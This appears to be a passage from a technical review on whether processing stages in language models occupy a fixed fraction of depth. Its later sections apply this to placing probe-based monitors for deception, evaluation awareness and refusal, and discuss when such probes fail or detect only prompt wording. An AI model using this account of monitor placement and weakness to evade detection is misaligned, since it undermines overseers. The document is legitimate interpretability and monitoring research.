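The width of a model can raise a CKA score by itself. Suppose two layers contain unrelated random vectors for n texts, with widths d₁ and d₂. Their expected score is then roughly

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)).

With 128 texts, two unrelated layers of width 768 would score about 0.86, and two of width 4,096 about 0.97. When there are many more dimensions than texts, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each text resembles only itself and the two layers' tables of dot products look alike. Small text samples would therefore make wide models look more similar than narrow ones.

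Lad and colleagues used batches of 128 texts and applied a version of CKA that corrects this bias. The bias should matter little for Anthropic's map, because the map compares directions for a vocabulary larger than the model's width. The nearest-neighbour score avoids the bias because it never compares a text with itself.

Each layer adds to the same stream, so in a deeper model one layer usually makes a smaller difference, and neighbouring layers look more alike. A bright block may therefore contain more layers even though no stage has become longer. Several layers of the deep model may also match one layer of the shallow model almost equally well, which makes the single best match unreliable. Late blocks need particular care because Men and colleagues' proof for random weights implies that late layers can look similar without any training.

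Whether a pattern appears can depend on the score used. Wolfram and Schein note that some earlier studies that used other measures found no diagonal. In their own method, looking at one neighbour instead of ten changed the scores, but the diagonal still appeared.

Eliasof compared four ways of measuring the narrowing on the same prompts:

| Version | Cases with the lowest point between the ends |
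|---|---|
| Token covariance, as defined above | 99.97% |
| Effective rank of the vectors themselves | 99.79% |
| Covariance with every token's vector scaled to the same length | 91.3% |
| Covariance without subtracting the average | 85.7% |

The third version uses rescaling to test whether very long vectors cause the dip. A single token with a very long vector can dominate the covariance and bring the effective rank close to 1, even if the other tokens stay as varied as before. Nanda left out the first four tokens when fitting the Qwen lens because their vectors were so long, so this is a realistic concern. The dip usually remained after rescaling, so long vectors probably don't account for all of it, but they may explain some cases.

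### Comparing the boundaries

The three schemes place their boundaries as follows:

| Scheme | Models | Early landmark | Midway change | Late landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | 16 open models | first layer, then a gradual change | about 50% | about 90% |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33–38% | about 60% | 92–96% |
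| Eliasof | Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | none given | 75% |

The late boundaries of the first two schemes nearly coincide. They also fit the result for Llama 2 70B, where the Chinese word overtook the English one at 89% of depth. Agreement is easiest to find near the end of the network, because the design makes models alike there and all the lenses converge. Eliasof's 75% instead marks the depth at which intermediate readouts were best at picking the right option. A model's internal state can favour an option well before the model has prepared the token that expresses it.

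The midway difference is probably also a matter of definition. Lad and colleagues place the change where the logit lens starts to become more confident. Anthropic's three regions have no boundary there, but an appendix to the study divides the workspace in two. From 38% to 58% of depth, the Jacobian lens recovers concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From about 62%, the logit lens begins to recover them too. In both studies, then, the logit lens becomes informative in the middle of the network, but Lad and colleagues mark the point where its confidence first rises, and Anthropic marks the point where its words start to make sense. The studies also used different models, so some of the gap may be real.

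The early landmarks have the least in common. Local attention, readable words and a narrow representation need not begin or end at the same depth. For example, a model could join its word fragments by 10% of depth and reach its lowest effective rank at 14%, while the Jacobian lens shows little before 38%.

Measurements of a single model help to separate disagreements of method from differences between models. Researchers have studied Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, in unusually many ways:

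| Measurement | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank is lowest | 4 | 14% | Eliasof |
| Effect of MLPs on recall is most concentrated | 5 | 18% | Choe and colleagues |
| Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" highly | 8–10 | 29–36% | *JLence* |
| Task explains most of the vector | 20 | 71% | Yan and colleagues |
| Vectors group by answer | 20 | 71% | Rana |
| Readouts best pick the right option | 21 | 75% | Eliasof |
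| Logit lens first ranks "Paris" highly | about 22 | 79% | *JLence* |

The results fall into two groups, one in the first ten layers and one at layers 20 to 22. This fits a broad division between processing the input and forming an answer. It fits less well with a strict sequence in which the model identifies the task, recalls a fact and then prepares its output, because the task signal peaks long after recall has begun. But the model may identify the task well before that signal peaks. To test the order of the stages, researchers would have to compare when each one begins, using the same prompts and token positions.

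## Whether stages keep a fixed fraction or a fixed number of layers

Different stages may follow different rules as models get deeper, and a straight line offers a simple way to check. Let B be the layer where a stage begins or a signal peaks in a model with L layers, and write

B = a + bL.

If the boundary sits at a fixed fraction of depth, a is 0 and b is that fraction. If it sits a fixed number of layers from the start, b is 0. If it sits a fixed number of layers from the end, b is 1 and a is zero or negative. Least-squares lines through the layers that three studies reported come out as follows:

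| Signal | Models | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors group by answer (Rana) | 4, with 16–42 layers | B ≈ 1 + 0.57L |
| MLP effect on recall peaks (Choe and colleagues) | 13, with 12–48 layers | B ≈ 0.7 + 0.18L |
| The same, without GPT-2 XL | 12, with 12–48 layers | B ≈ 4 + 0.04L |
| Final rise of the Chinese word begins (Wendler and colleagues) | 3, with 32–80 layers | B = L − 4 |

As in the earlier comparisons, Rana's answer onset stays close to a fixed fraction of depth, and the final rise of the output word stays close to a fixed number of layers from the end. The pattern for recall is unclear, because it is close to a fixed fraction with GPT-2 XL included but close to a fixed number of layers from the start without it. None of these lines is precise. Rana's is based on only four models, and Llama-3.1-8B lies four layers below it.

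### How far each layer turns the vector

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different depths without defining stages. For every token, it measured the angle by which each layer turns that token's vector. The pruning scores of Gromov and colleagues and of Men and colleagues are based on the same angle.

In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned each token's vector by nearly 90°, while the middle layers each turned it by roughly 26°. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The exceptions, whose vectors stopped turning early, were mostly the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the turns at the two ends stayed about the same size, but the average turn in the middle shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

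A model with twice as many layers therefore makes turns about half as large in its middle layers, and their sum hardly changes. This suggests that the layers at each end do a fixed job, while the middle layers divide about the same amount of work into more, smaller steps. If deeper models instead matched shallow ones layer for layer from the bottom and used the extra layers for new, more abstract work, we would not expect the middle turns to shrink.

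The result supports ends of constant length and a middle that grows with the model, but each end here is only one layer long. If a stage starts a third of the way through the middle layers, it starts about 8.3 layers up in a 24-layer model (35% of depth) and 27 layers up in an 80-layer model (34%), which is almost impossible to tell from a fixed fraction. A fixed number of layers at each end would make a practical difference only if the ends were several layers long. The angles can't rule out longer ends, because a five-layer output stage could make small turns that still determine the answer.

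Liu and colleagues also asked how extra layers improve predictions. They fitted the prediction error, or loss, of about 200 models from an earlier DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, with the formula

loss = c₁/m^α₁ + c₂/L^α₂ + c₃/D^α₃ + constant,

where m is the model's width and D is the amount of training data. The exponent for depth, α₂, came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly as 1/L. They think that many layers make similar, imperfect contributions whose errors partly cancel, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces noise.

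The middle layers may still do different things. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions, and that a deeper model enlarges every group in proportion, so each group would take up a fixed fraction of the middle layers. As an example, they repeated causal tracing on Pythia-12B with the Space Needle prompt and found an earlier and a later group of layers, much as Meng and colleagues had in GPT-2 XL. Because this example covers only one prompt in one model, it can't show how the groups grow with depth.

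### A final phase of about 15 layers

Ng, whose layer-repetition experiments raised benchmark scores, proposes a much larger fixed number of layers at the end of the model. Ng divides a model into encoding, reasoning and decoding phases, where decoding turns a language-independent representation back into words. In 2026, Ng estimated that decoding takes about 15 layers, using 64 sentences in eight languages and five models with 36 to 92 layers.

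The table compares that estimate with a fixed fraction set to agree with it at 36 layers.

| Model depth | Onset if the final phase has 15 layers | Length of the final phase if onset stays at 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 36 layers | 58% | 15 layers |
| 60 layers | 75% | 25 layers |
| 92 layers | 84% | 38 layers |

In the deepest model, the fixed-fraction and fixed-number rules differ by 23 layers, so even a rough measurement should separate them. Ng read the boundaries off curves, so they could be off by a few layers. Ng's own figure for Qwen3.5-27B is nearer 19 layers than 15. Using 19 instead of 15 would move the onset in a 60-layer model from 75% to 68% of the model's depth.

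The final phase also can't stay at 15 layers in shallow models. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16, so a 15-layer final phase would leave one layer for everything else, and Rana found that vectors in that model begin to group by answer at layer 10. At best, the final phase has a fixed number of layers only above some minimum depth and is shorter in shallower models.

Ng's 15 layers don't necessarily conflict with the five layers over which the Chinese word's probability rose in Llama 2. A model could begin to move away from a language-neutral representation well before the right word becomes likely.

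### Depth as a continuous coordinate

The fixed-fraction claim has a mathematical argument behind it. Suppose that each layer makes a small change, and that the changes get smaller as the model gets deeper:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + (1/L) f(h(ℓ−1), ℓ/L).

The function f gives the direction and speed of the change at each depth. Write s for ℓ/L, which runs from 0 at the embedding to 1 at the last layer. As L grows, the steps merge into a continuous path:

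dh/ds = f(h, s).

This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and each layer is one step in solving it. Two models that approximate the same equation have nearly the same vector at the same s, however many layers each has. If trained models behave like this, relative depth is the natural coordinate, and the layer number only counts the steps taken so far.

The difficulty is that layers normally start training with independent random weights, so neighbouring layers have no reason to resemble each other. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) proves that the continuous limit survives training if the network starts from suitable weights, for example with some of them identical in every layer. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, removed this restriction. The proof covers residual networks, the broad class of networks whose layers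 add to a running vector. After a fixed number of training steps, the output of such a network differs from its continuous limit by an amount of order

1/L + 1/√(LM),

where M is the number of units in each layer, such as neurons in an MLP or heads in an attention block. The first term comes from taking finite steps. The second comes from the random starting weights, whose effects average out over all the units in all the layers. Going from 24 to 96 layers cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to a half.

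Chizat's theorem applies only to networks that scale each layer's addition in proportion to 1/L. It also assumes that the residual stream's width is fixed, whereas larger language models are usually wider as well as deeper. A second theorem, for networks made only of MLPs, accounts for width and shows that the error stays small if L is large and the layers together have many more units than the stream has dimensions.

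A different scaling leads to a different limit. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that independent random weights with additions scaled by 1/√L give a stochastic differential equation, in which noise also moves the vector. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction. In a stochastic equation, s still plays the role of time, so this limit is compatible with a fixed fraction. But the noise differs between networks, so only the average behaviour of two networks would have to match.

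Gibson and Reisinger (2026) proved in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* that transformers trained with AdamW, the method used to train most large language models, converge to a continuous limit. Their transformers have no MLPs, normalisation or causal mask (which stops a token from attending to later ones), so the result doesn't cover GPT-style models.

These theorems compare networks that differ in size but share a design, data and training procedure, so none of them implies that Qwen and Llama should have the same stages at the same depth. A model family with a different design or different data may have a different f, and the same landmark could then occur at a different value of s.

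### Do trained layers follow a smooth path?

Experiments on trained networks give the smooth version of the theory only partial support. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues found that trained weights often scale with depth in ways the usual ODE theory does not assume. Depending on the activation function and other details, the limit could be a different ODE, a stochastic equation or neither. In an example from *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), the rescaled weights of a network with the smooth activation function tanh approached a continuous function of the layer. In a network with ReLU, which has a kink at zero, even the running total of the weights approached an irregular curve.

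Language models don't look smooth from one layer to the next either. On a smooth path, neighbouring layers would add to the vector in nearly the same direction, but Liu and colleagues found only weak correlation between neighbouring layers' additions in the models they tested. They also trained small networks with L layers to imitate a much deeper one. The small networks' loss eventually fell as 1/L³ when the deep network used the same weights in every layer, which makes its path smooth, but it fell as 1/L, close to the rate in real language models, when the deep network's layers had independent weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models mostly average over similar layers and don't trace a smooth path.

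This conclusion may conflict with Chizat's theory less than it seems to. The theory's smooth path is an average over many random units, so individual layers' updates can point in quite different directions while their running total stays close to the path. The random error is 1/√(LM), so its square, 1/(LM), also falls as 1/L. Weak correlation between neighbouring layers is therefore evidence against smooth individual steps, but it doesn't refute the fixed-fraction claim.

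A model can also be designed so that its stages keep a fixed fraction of the layers. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) describes models whose weights are functions of a continuous layer index and whose performance is comparable to that of GPT models. A language model can evidently work well with this design, but ordinary training may not produce the same arrangement. Among conventionally trained models, the most direct evidence for a fixed fraction is still the match that Csordás and colleagues found between layers at equal relative depth in two Qwen2.5 models.

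### The same grammar at different depths

Released models of different depths usually also differ in width and training. Small transformers trained on artificial languages avoid much of this problem. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated sentences from a tree of rules that expand abstract symbols into more specific ones and finally into tokens. Two languages shared the upper rules but not the lower ones, so a sentence and its translation had the same abstract content but different surface forms.

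Doshi and colleagues' main experiments used a four-level grammar, for which the best method of predicting the next token takes seven steps, working up from the tokens to the abstract symbols and then back down to the next token. In the trained transformers, a sentence and its translation had the most similar representations in the middle layers, which is consistent with this method. When they trained deeper transformers on the same data, this similarity profile stretched across all the layers, provided the model had enough layers for the task.

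This is the best-controlled evidence for a fixed fraction, because the task stayed the same while the depth changed. But it relies on the overall shape of the curves, so it can't rule out a shift of a layer or two at the stage boundaries.

The same study also found that changing the training text can shift the stages, even when the models have the same design and number of layers. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced 10% of the language-specific parts of each sentence with their translations, imitating people who mix two languages. Without this mixing, the transformers tended to learn a shortcut. They worked upwards through most of the network and made the whole descent in the final layer, so the similarity between translations peaked near the end instead of in the middle.

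*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) had models predict the last token of sentences from a related grammar with three levels. When every sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer transformer learned the levels one after another during training. Once the model had learned k levels, a probe on the output of layer k could recover the best prediction those levels allow. In a three-layer model, one layer per level is also a third of the depth per level, so this experiment can't distinguish a fixed number of layers from a fixed fraction.

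Parley then let the shape of the tree vary, so the model also had to work out how the tokens were grouped. In transformers with six and 12 layers, the most abstract information was decodable from about the middle onwards (layer 3 and layer 6, respectively), and the second half of each network refined the prediction. This fits a fixed fraction of depth and contradicts a fixed number of layers. The 12-layer model learned no better than the six-layer one, so it seems to have spread the computation over more layers than the task required.

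The depth at which the models reached their output changed during training, though. Early on, when the models used only the last few tokens, the prediction stopped improving after the first few layers. The remaining layers contributed only later in training. A model that has learned less of its task can therefore reach its output at a lower relative depth than a fully trained model with the same number of layers.

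### Code concepts in Qwen and DeepSeek

Two models of similar size can place the same concepts very differently. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on programming concepts such as the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction. The comparison covered 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust.

For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in many ways and kept the MLP outputs that were active in all of them. Call this set A. Other prompts contained the same keyword outside its normal role, for example in a comment, and gave a second set, B. The share

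|A without B| / |A|

estimates how much of the activity belongs to the concept and not just to the word "for".

Largely the same concepts had a high share in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the share peaked at different layers. For both languages, the peak was around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek. Models of this size typically have about 30 layers, which would put the peaks near 60% and 20% of depth. The peaks could be at the same relative depth only if Qwen had well over twice as many layers as DeepSeek. They are also at different distances from the first layer, and they could be at the same distance from the last layer only if Qwen had 11 or 12 more layers than DeepSeek.

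Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Wilam counted an output as active if its absolute value exceeded 0.5, and used that threshold for both models, so a model with larger activations would tend to have more active outputs. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every output passed. A second measurement reverses the order and puts Qwen earlier. For six simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break", the number of active outputs rose sharply at layers 2–3 in Qwen, but stayed close to zero in DeepSeek until layers 10–12.

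The study gives good reason to doubt that a layer that works in one model family will work in another, but comparing two models can't show what causes the difference. Wilam leaves open whether the cause is the training data, the design or chance.

### When a model runs its layers more than once

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times, so its depth can be either the number of distinct layers or the total number of layer runs. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked for the workspace band in two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layer runs. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in this study, and two closing layers, which makes 68 layer runs. For comparison, they placed the band of Qwen3.6-27B, a non-looped model, at layers 24–48 of 64,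 or 38–75% of depth.

In Ouro, the band appeared in all four loops, at layers 24–40 of 48. That is 50–83% of the depth of each loop, but across all 192 layer runs, the band falls at 13–21%, 38–46%, 63–71% and 88–96% of total depth. Its edges were not sharp. In the last loop, the lens found 22.3 instances of the tracked concepts per layer inside the band and 16.6 outside it.

The repetition comes from Ouro's training, which requires a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its content into output form, and the next one rebuilds the concepts. Later loops can still make progress on the problem. With a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop's band showed only boots and shoes, while the second showed "Italy".

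Huginn had no band at a fixed depth. The capital of "the country famous for sushi", Tokyo, became readable by the second or third run of the core and remained so through the sixteenth. The lens found concepts at a fairly constant rate through most of the network, and the rate rose clearly only at the very end. Huginn feeds the encoded prompt back into the core on every run, which keeps the content readable. When the researchers removed this input halfway through, the answer's typical rank fell from 11th to 2,749th within one run.

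For models like these, a claim about relative depth has to say whether the total is all layer runs or the layers in one loop. Wang and Reid found both totals useful in Ouro. A layer run's average effect on the final output depended on its place among all 192 runs, and runs of the same physical layer were no more alike in this effect than other pairs. However, a run's effect on the end of its own loop closely resembled that of the matching run in other loops.

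Their work on Huginn also revealed a problem that could affect ordinary models. The Jacobian lens weakens with distance from the layer it is aimed at, so when they aimed lenses at only four points, concepts seemed to accumulate as Huginn ran. Most of that trend disappeared when they aimed a lens at the end of every run of the core. In an ordinary deep model, a lens that works only within a certain number of layers of the output could make a stage seem to start a fixed number of layers from the end, even if it actually starts at a fixed fraction of the model's depth.

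### Moving early work into a lookup table

DeepSeek's Engram changes where stages fall by moving some of the early processing out of the layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes it as a large table of learned vectors for short token sequences. At certain layers, the model looks up the last two or three tokens and adds the result to the residual stream, scaled by a gate.

An ordinary model has to assemble such phrases itself. In an example the paper takes from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented a country. By layer 4 it represented a royal title, and it did not represent Diana until layer 6. A lookup could supply much of this in one step.

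DeepSeek compared two 30-layer models with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. One had Engram modules at layers 2 and 15. For each layer of that model, DeepSeek took the five layers of the ordinary model with the highest CKA scores and calculated their weighted average position. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the ordinary one, so what was 17% of the way through one model matched a point 40% of the way through the other. Since both models have 30 layers, neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number of layers can explain the shift.

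The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The five best matches may be spread over a wide block of similar layers, and the comparison used the last token of names, where a table of short phrases should help most. Logit lens readings support the direction, because the Engram model's early layers were closer to its final prediction.

The table itself worked best near the bottom of the model. When DeepSeek tried a single module at different depths in a 12-layer model, layer 2 gave the lowest loss, and later positions did worse. At layer 1, the gate's input contains too little context to show whether the stored phrase fits. Much higher up, the model has already done the computation that the table could have saved.

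Engram is no longer limited to experimental models. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has Engram modules at layers 2 and 15. If they have the same effect there, a rule fitted to older designs would place that model's early stages at later layers than they occupy.

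## Can a monitor use the same relative depth in a new model?

The builder of a monitor doesn't need to know exactly where a stage begins, only a layer where the monitor works nearly as well as it could. In the earlier example, a monitor at layer 24 of a 32-layer model would move to layer 60 of an 80-layer one under the fixed-fraction claim. If the monitor is a linear probe for deception, the case for training the new probe there, without trying other layers, has three premises:

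1. Both models represent deception in a form that a probe can read.
2. They do so at a common relative depth.
3. Reading at that depth loses little accuracy compared with reading at the best layer.

The builder can reuse only the choice of layer and still has to train a new probe on the new model's activations. Probing every layer instead may take little extra work, since a single run of the model yields the vectors of all its layers. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, made 480 probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, six at each of its 80 layers. But choosing among layers takes labelled examples that resemble the cases the monitor will face, and there may be none for a model that hides its deception. A rule about depth is most useful in that situation, but also hardest to check, because checking it takes the same kind of examples.

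The first premise can fail, at least for small models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70–80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% in versions trained to reason. In the smallest models, a monitor would not work at any layer. Builders more often move to a larger model, where this premise is more likely to hold.

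### Measuring the loss

Let D(ℓ) be how well a probe at layer ℓ of the new model detects the property, L the model's number of layers, and r the relative depth that worked in the old model. The third premise is about

loss = D(best layer) − D(layer nearest to rL).

A common choice for D is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

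The loss can be tiny even if the best layer moves a long way. These AUROC values are invented:

| Relative depth | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| 50% | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.740 |
| 70% | 0.910 | 0.905 | 0.660 |
| 90% | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.610 |

How much a monitor loses by reading a new model at the old model's peak depth depends on the shape of the new model's curve, not just on the distance between the two peaks. The old model's peak is at 50%. Model A's is at 90%, yet reading A at 50% loses only 0.005. Model B's peak is at 30%, half as far from 50%, but reading B at 50% loses 0.170.

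When the curve is flat, the location of its peak depends largely on chance. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples, an AUROC near 0.91 has a sampling error of about 0.015, twice the gap between the highest and lowest of A's top four values. Another sample could easily put A's peak at 30% depth. Chance also inflates the loss, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Choosing the best layer on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half avoids this inflation.

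### Three concepts in three models

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a depth of about 44% for three models before seeing any results (layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B). They then tested three probes at ten depths from 12.5% to 87.5%. The probes detect whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model cannot reach the right answer to a question. The third probe reads the prompt before the model has written anything.

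The chosen depth, 44%, never scored more than 0.006 below the best of the ten, although the best depth varied. For unreachable answers, the best depth was 87.5% in Llama, 56% in Qwen and 50% in Gemma, and 44% scored lower by 0.006, 0.003 and 0.004 respectively. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best layer on one part of the held-out data and scored it on another, the loss still didn't exceed 0.006.

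Their figures also allow a comparison of three ways to carry Llama's layer 14 over to Gemma, which has 16 more layers:

| Rule | Gemma layer | Loss, truth | Loss, sentiment | Loss, unreachable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Same distance from the end | 30 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Same layer number | 15, the nearest tested | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.078 |

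Choosing a layer by relative depth works best, but counting from the end works nearly as well. The bigger risk is reading from too early a layer. From 37.5% of depth upwards, no curve varied by more than 0.04, while at 12.5% the loss reached 0.15 for truth and 0.29 for unreachable answers, both in Gemma. These results support a rule such as "somewhere in the middle" more than any exact match between layers.

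The test was also fairly easy, because each probe's training and test examples came from the same dataset. A deployed monitor has to work on text unlike its training examples, and the best layer for that text may be different.

Probe accuracy that levels off at a certain depth in one model may not do so in another. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found that probes for a model's awareness of what it knows levelled off in accuracy at around the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B, or 19% of the way through its 26 layers. In Pythia 12B, accuracy kept rising slowly through the network, so a monitor placed at 19% depth there would be less accurate than one placed later.

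The choice of depth matters more for tools that change a model's behaviour than for tools that only read it. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards true answers by adding a vector to the residual stream, with a fixed limit on side effects at each layer. In Gemma, the steering effect was 0.561 at 44% of depth and 0.046 at 56%, although a truth probe worked about equally well at both depths.

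### Where published monitors read

Researchers have chosen layers in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues searched all 80 layers for the best detector of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared three layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT to see where removing parts of the refusal signal had the most effect. For personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B, *PERSONA* (2026) tried five layers, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) settled on a layer with stable effects. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) read six layers at once to detect deception and sabotage. The refusal and personality studies chose their layers by changing the model's behaviour, so they may not be the best layers for a detector.

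| Property | Model | Layers | Layer used | Relative depth | How chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | several large models | varies | six layers | 30–90% | evenly spaced | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| Truth | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 14 | 44% | set in advance | Sadeghi and Becker |
| Truth | Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 21 | 44% | set in advance | Sadeghi and Becker |
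| Truth | smallest Qwen2.5 | 24 | 16 | 67% | best layer | *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* |
| Truth | largest Qwen2.5 | 80 | 64 | 80% | best layer | *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* |
| Refusal | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 42 | 20 | 48% | strongest of three | *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* |
| Altruism | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | stable effects | *Persona Vectors in Games* |
| Personality traits | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 20 | 71% | best of five | *PERSONA* |
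| Evaluation awareness | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 23–24 | 29–30% | best layer | Nguyen and colleagues |

The single layers range from 29% to 80% of depth, so no one depth is the usual choice for every property. Truth detectors alone range from 44% to 80%. This range is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because the 44% layer was chosen in advance and the other two figures are peaks, whose positions vary. The agreement between the two personality studies doesn't support the argument, since both used versions of the same model.

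The word "refusal" can also cover several signals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* separated a part of refusal tied to harmful content from a part tied to questions about the model itself. Removing the harmful-content part had almost no effect at layer 9 (0.05) and a strong effect at layer 20 (0.85). Removing the part tied to questions about the model already had a moderate effect at layer 9 (0.35). A builder who reused a refusal monitor's layer in a new model would need to know which part the old monitor had detected.

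Anthropic found a similar split in its 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Two forms of introspection were most sensitive at the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and a third form was most sensitive at an earlier layer. To test one of the first two, the researchers added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. To test the third form, the researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model usually called the word an accident, but tended to accept it as intended if they had also injected the matching concept earlier in the text.

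The two-thirds figure is the depth at which injection works. The model can respond to an injected concept only in layers above the injection point, so a probe for whether it has detected the concept might have to read from a layer above two-thirds depth.

### The moving peak of evaluation awareness

Relative depth seems to fail most clearly for evaluation awareness. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 11 models. Manek used 203 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt's answer pointed to testing and the other's to deployment. At each layer, the average difference between the paired prompts' vectors at the answer token defines a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its tokens' vectors lie along that direction, on average. The test set had 200 evaluation prompts and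 200 deployment prompts.

| Model | Peak depth | Layer | AUROC at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.330 | 8 of 24 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.960 | 27 of 28 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.970 | 35 of 36 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.560 | about 16 of 28 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.021 | 1 of 48 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.031 | 2 of 64 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.885 | 23 of 26 | 0.756 |
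| Gemma 2 9B | 0.976 | 41 of 42 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.304 | 14 of 46 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.375 | 6 of 16 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.430 | 12 of 28 | 0.694 |

Manek concludes that in Qwen and Gemma the signal moves from late layers to early ones as models grow. The peak moves across almost the whole network within one family, which would refute the second premise if the signal were much weaker away from the peak. Manek's paper doesn't show whether it is, because it gives only the peaks and not the scores at other depths. At the depth where the 3B model peaked, Qwen 14B might score 0.01 below its own peak, or 0.2 below. Gemma 27B's peak is weak evidence of where the signal is, because 0.586 is close to guessing and is the highest of 46 values with a sampling error of about 0.03.

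The earliest peaks have a simpler explanation than a change in how large models recognise tests. Manek read the vector that enters each layer, and the vector that enters layer 1 is just the token's embedding. In Qwen 14B, then, the score of a prompt with T tokens is

score = (1/T) Σ e(token)·v,

where e(token) is a token's embedding and v is the probe direction. Each token contributes a fixed amount wherever it stands, so "the user is testing the model" and "the model is testing the user" get the same score. At that point the model has not yet combined any words, so the probe can only be detecting vocabulary.

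The direction v is also odd because Manek computed it at the answer token, such as "A" or "B", whose vector contains no information about the question before layer 1. If every answer was one of those two letters, v is the difference between their embeddings. An AUROC of 0.754 along such a direction would reflect different wording in the two kinds of prompt, not awareness. In Qwen 32B, the peak comes after only one layer, so wording is the most likely explanation there too.

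Manek suggests instead that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early. But a vector that contains information from only one token can't encode a property of the whole prompt. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, but this doesn't rule out that the probe relies on wording, because a probe can pick up telltale words in prompts that a model has never seen. Wording doesn't explain, however, why the peaks in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models come so late.

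An earlier paper, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), reports that model families show evaluation awareness at similar relative depths, mostly in the early-to-middle layers. But its peak for Qwen 2.5 32B was also at layer 2, and its peak for Gemma 3 27B was at layer 3. The paper excluded the Qwen models from its main analysis because of concerns about contamination, and their peaks tended to lie at different depths from those of other families. Its claim of similar depths therefore depends partly on leaving out a family that didn't fit. The paper used the same probing method and test set as Manek, so its agreement on layer 2 confirms the measurement but adds no support for the interpretation.

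Nguyen and colleagues tested for some surface cues. Their probe at layer 23 of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Length or formatting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but they did not test for vocabulary. A classifier that only counts words would be a better control, and it would need no access to the model.

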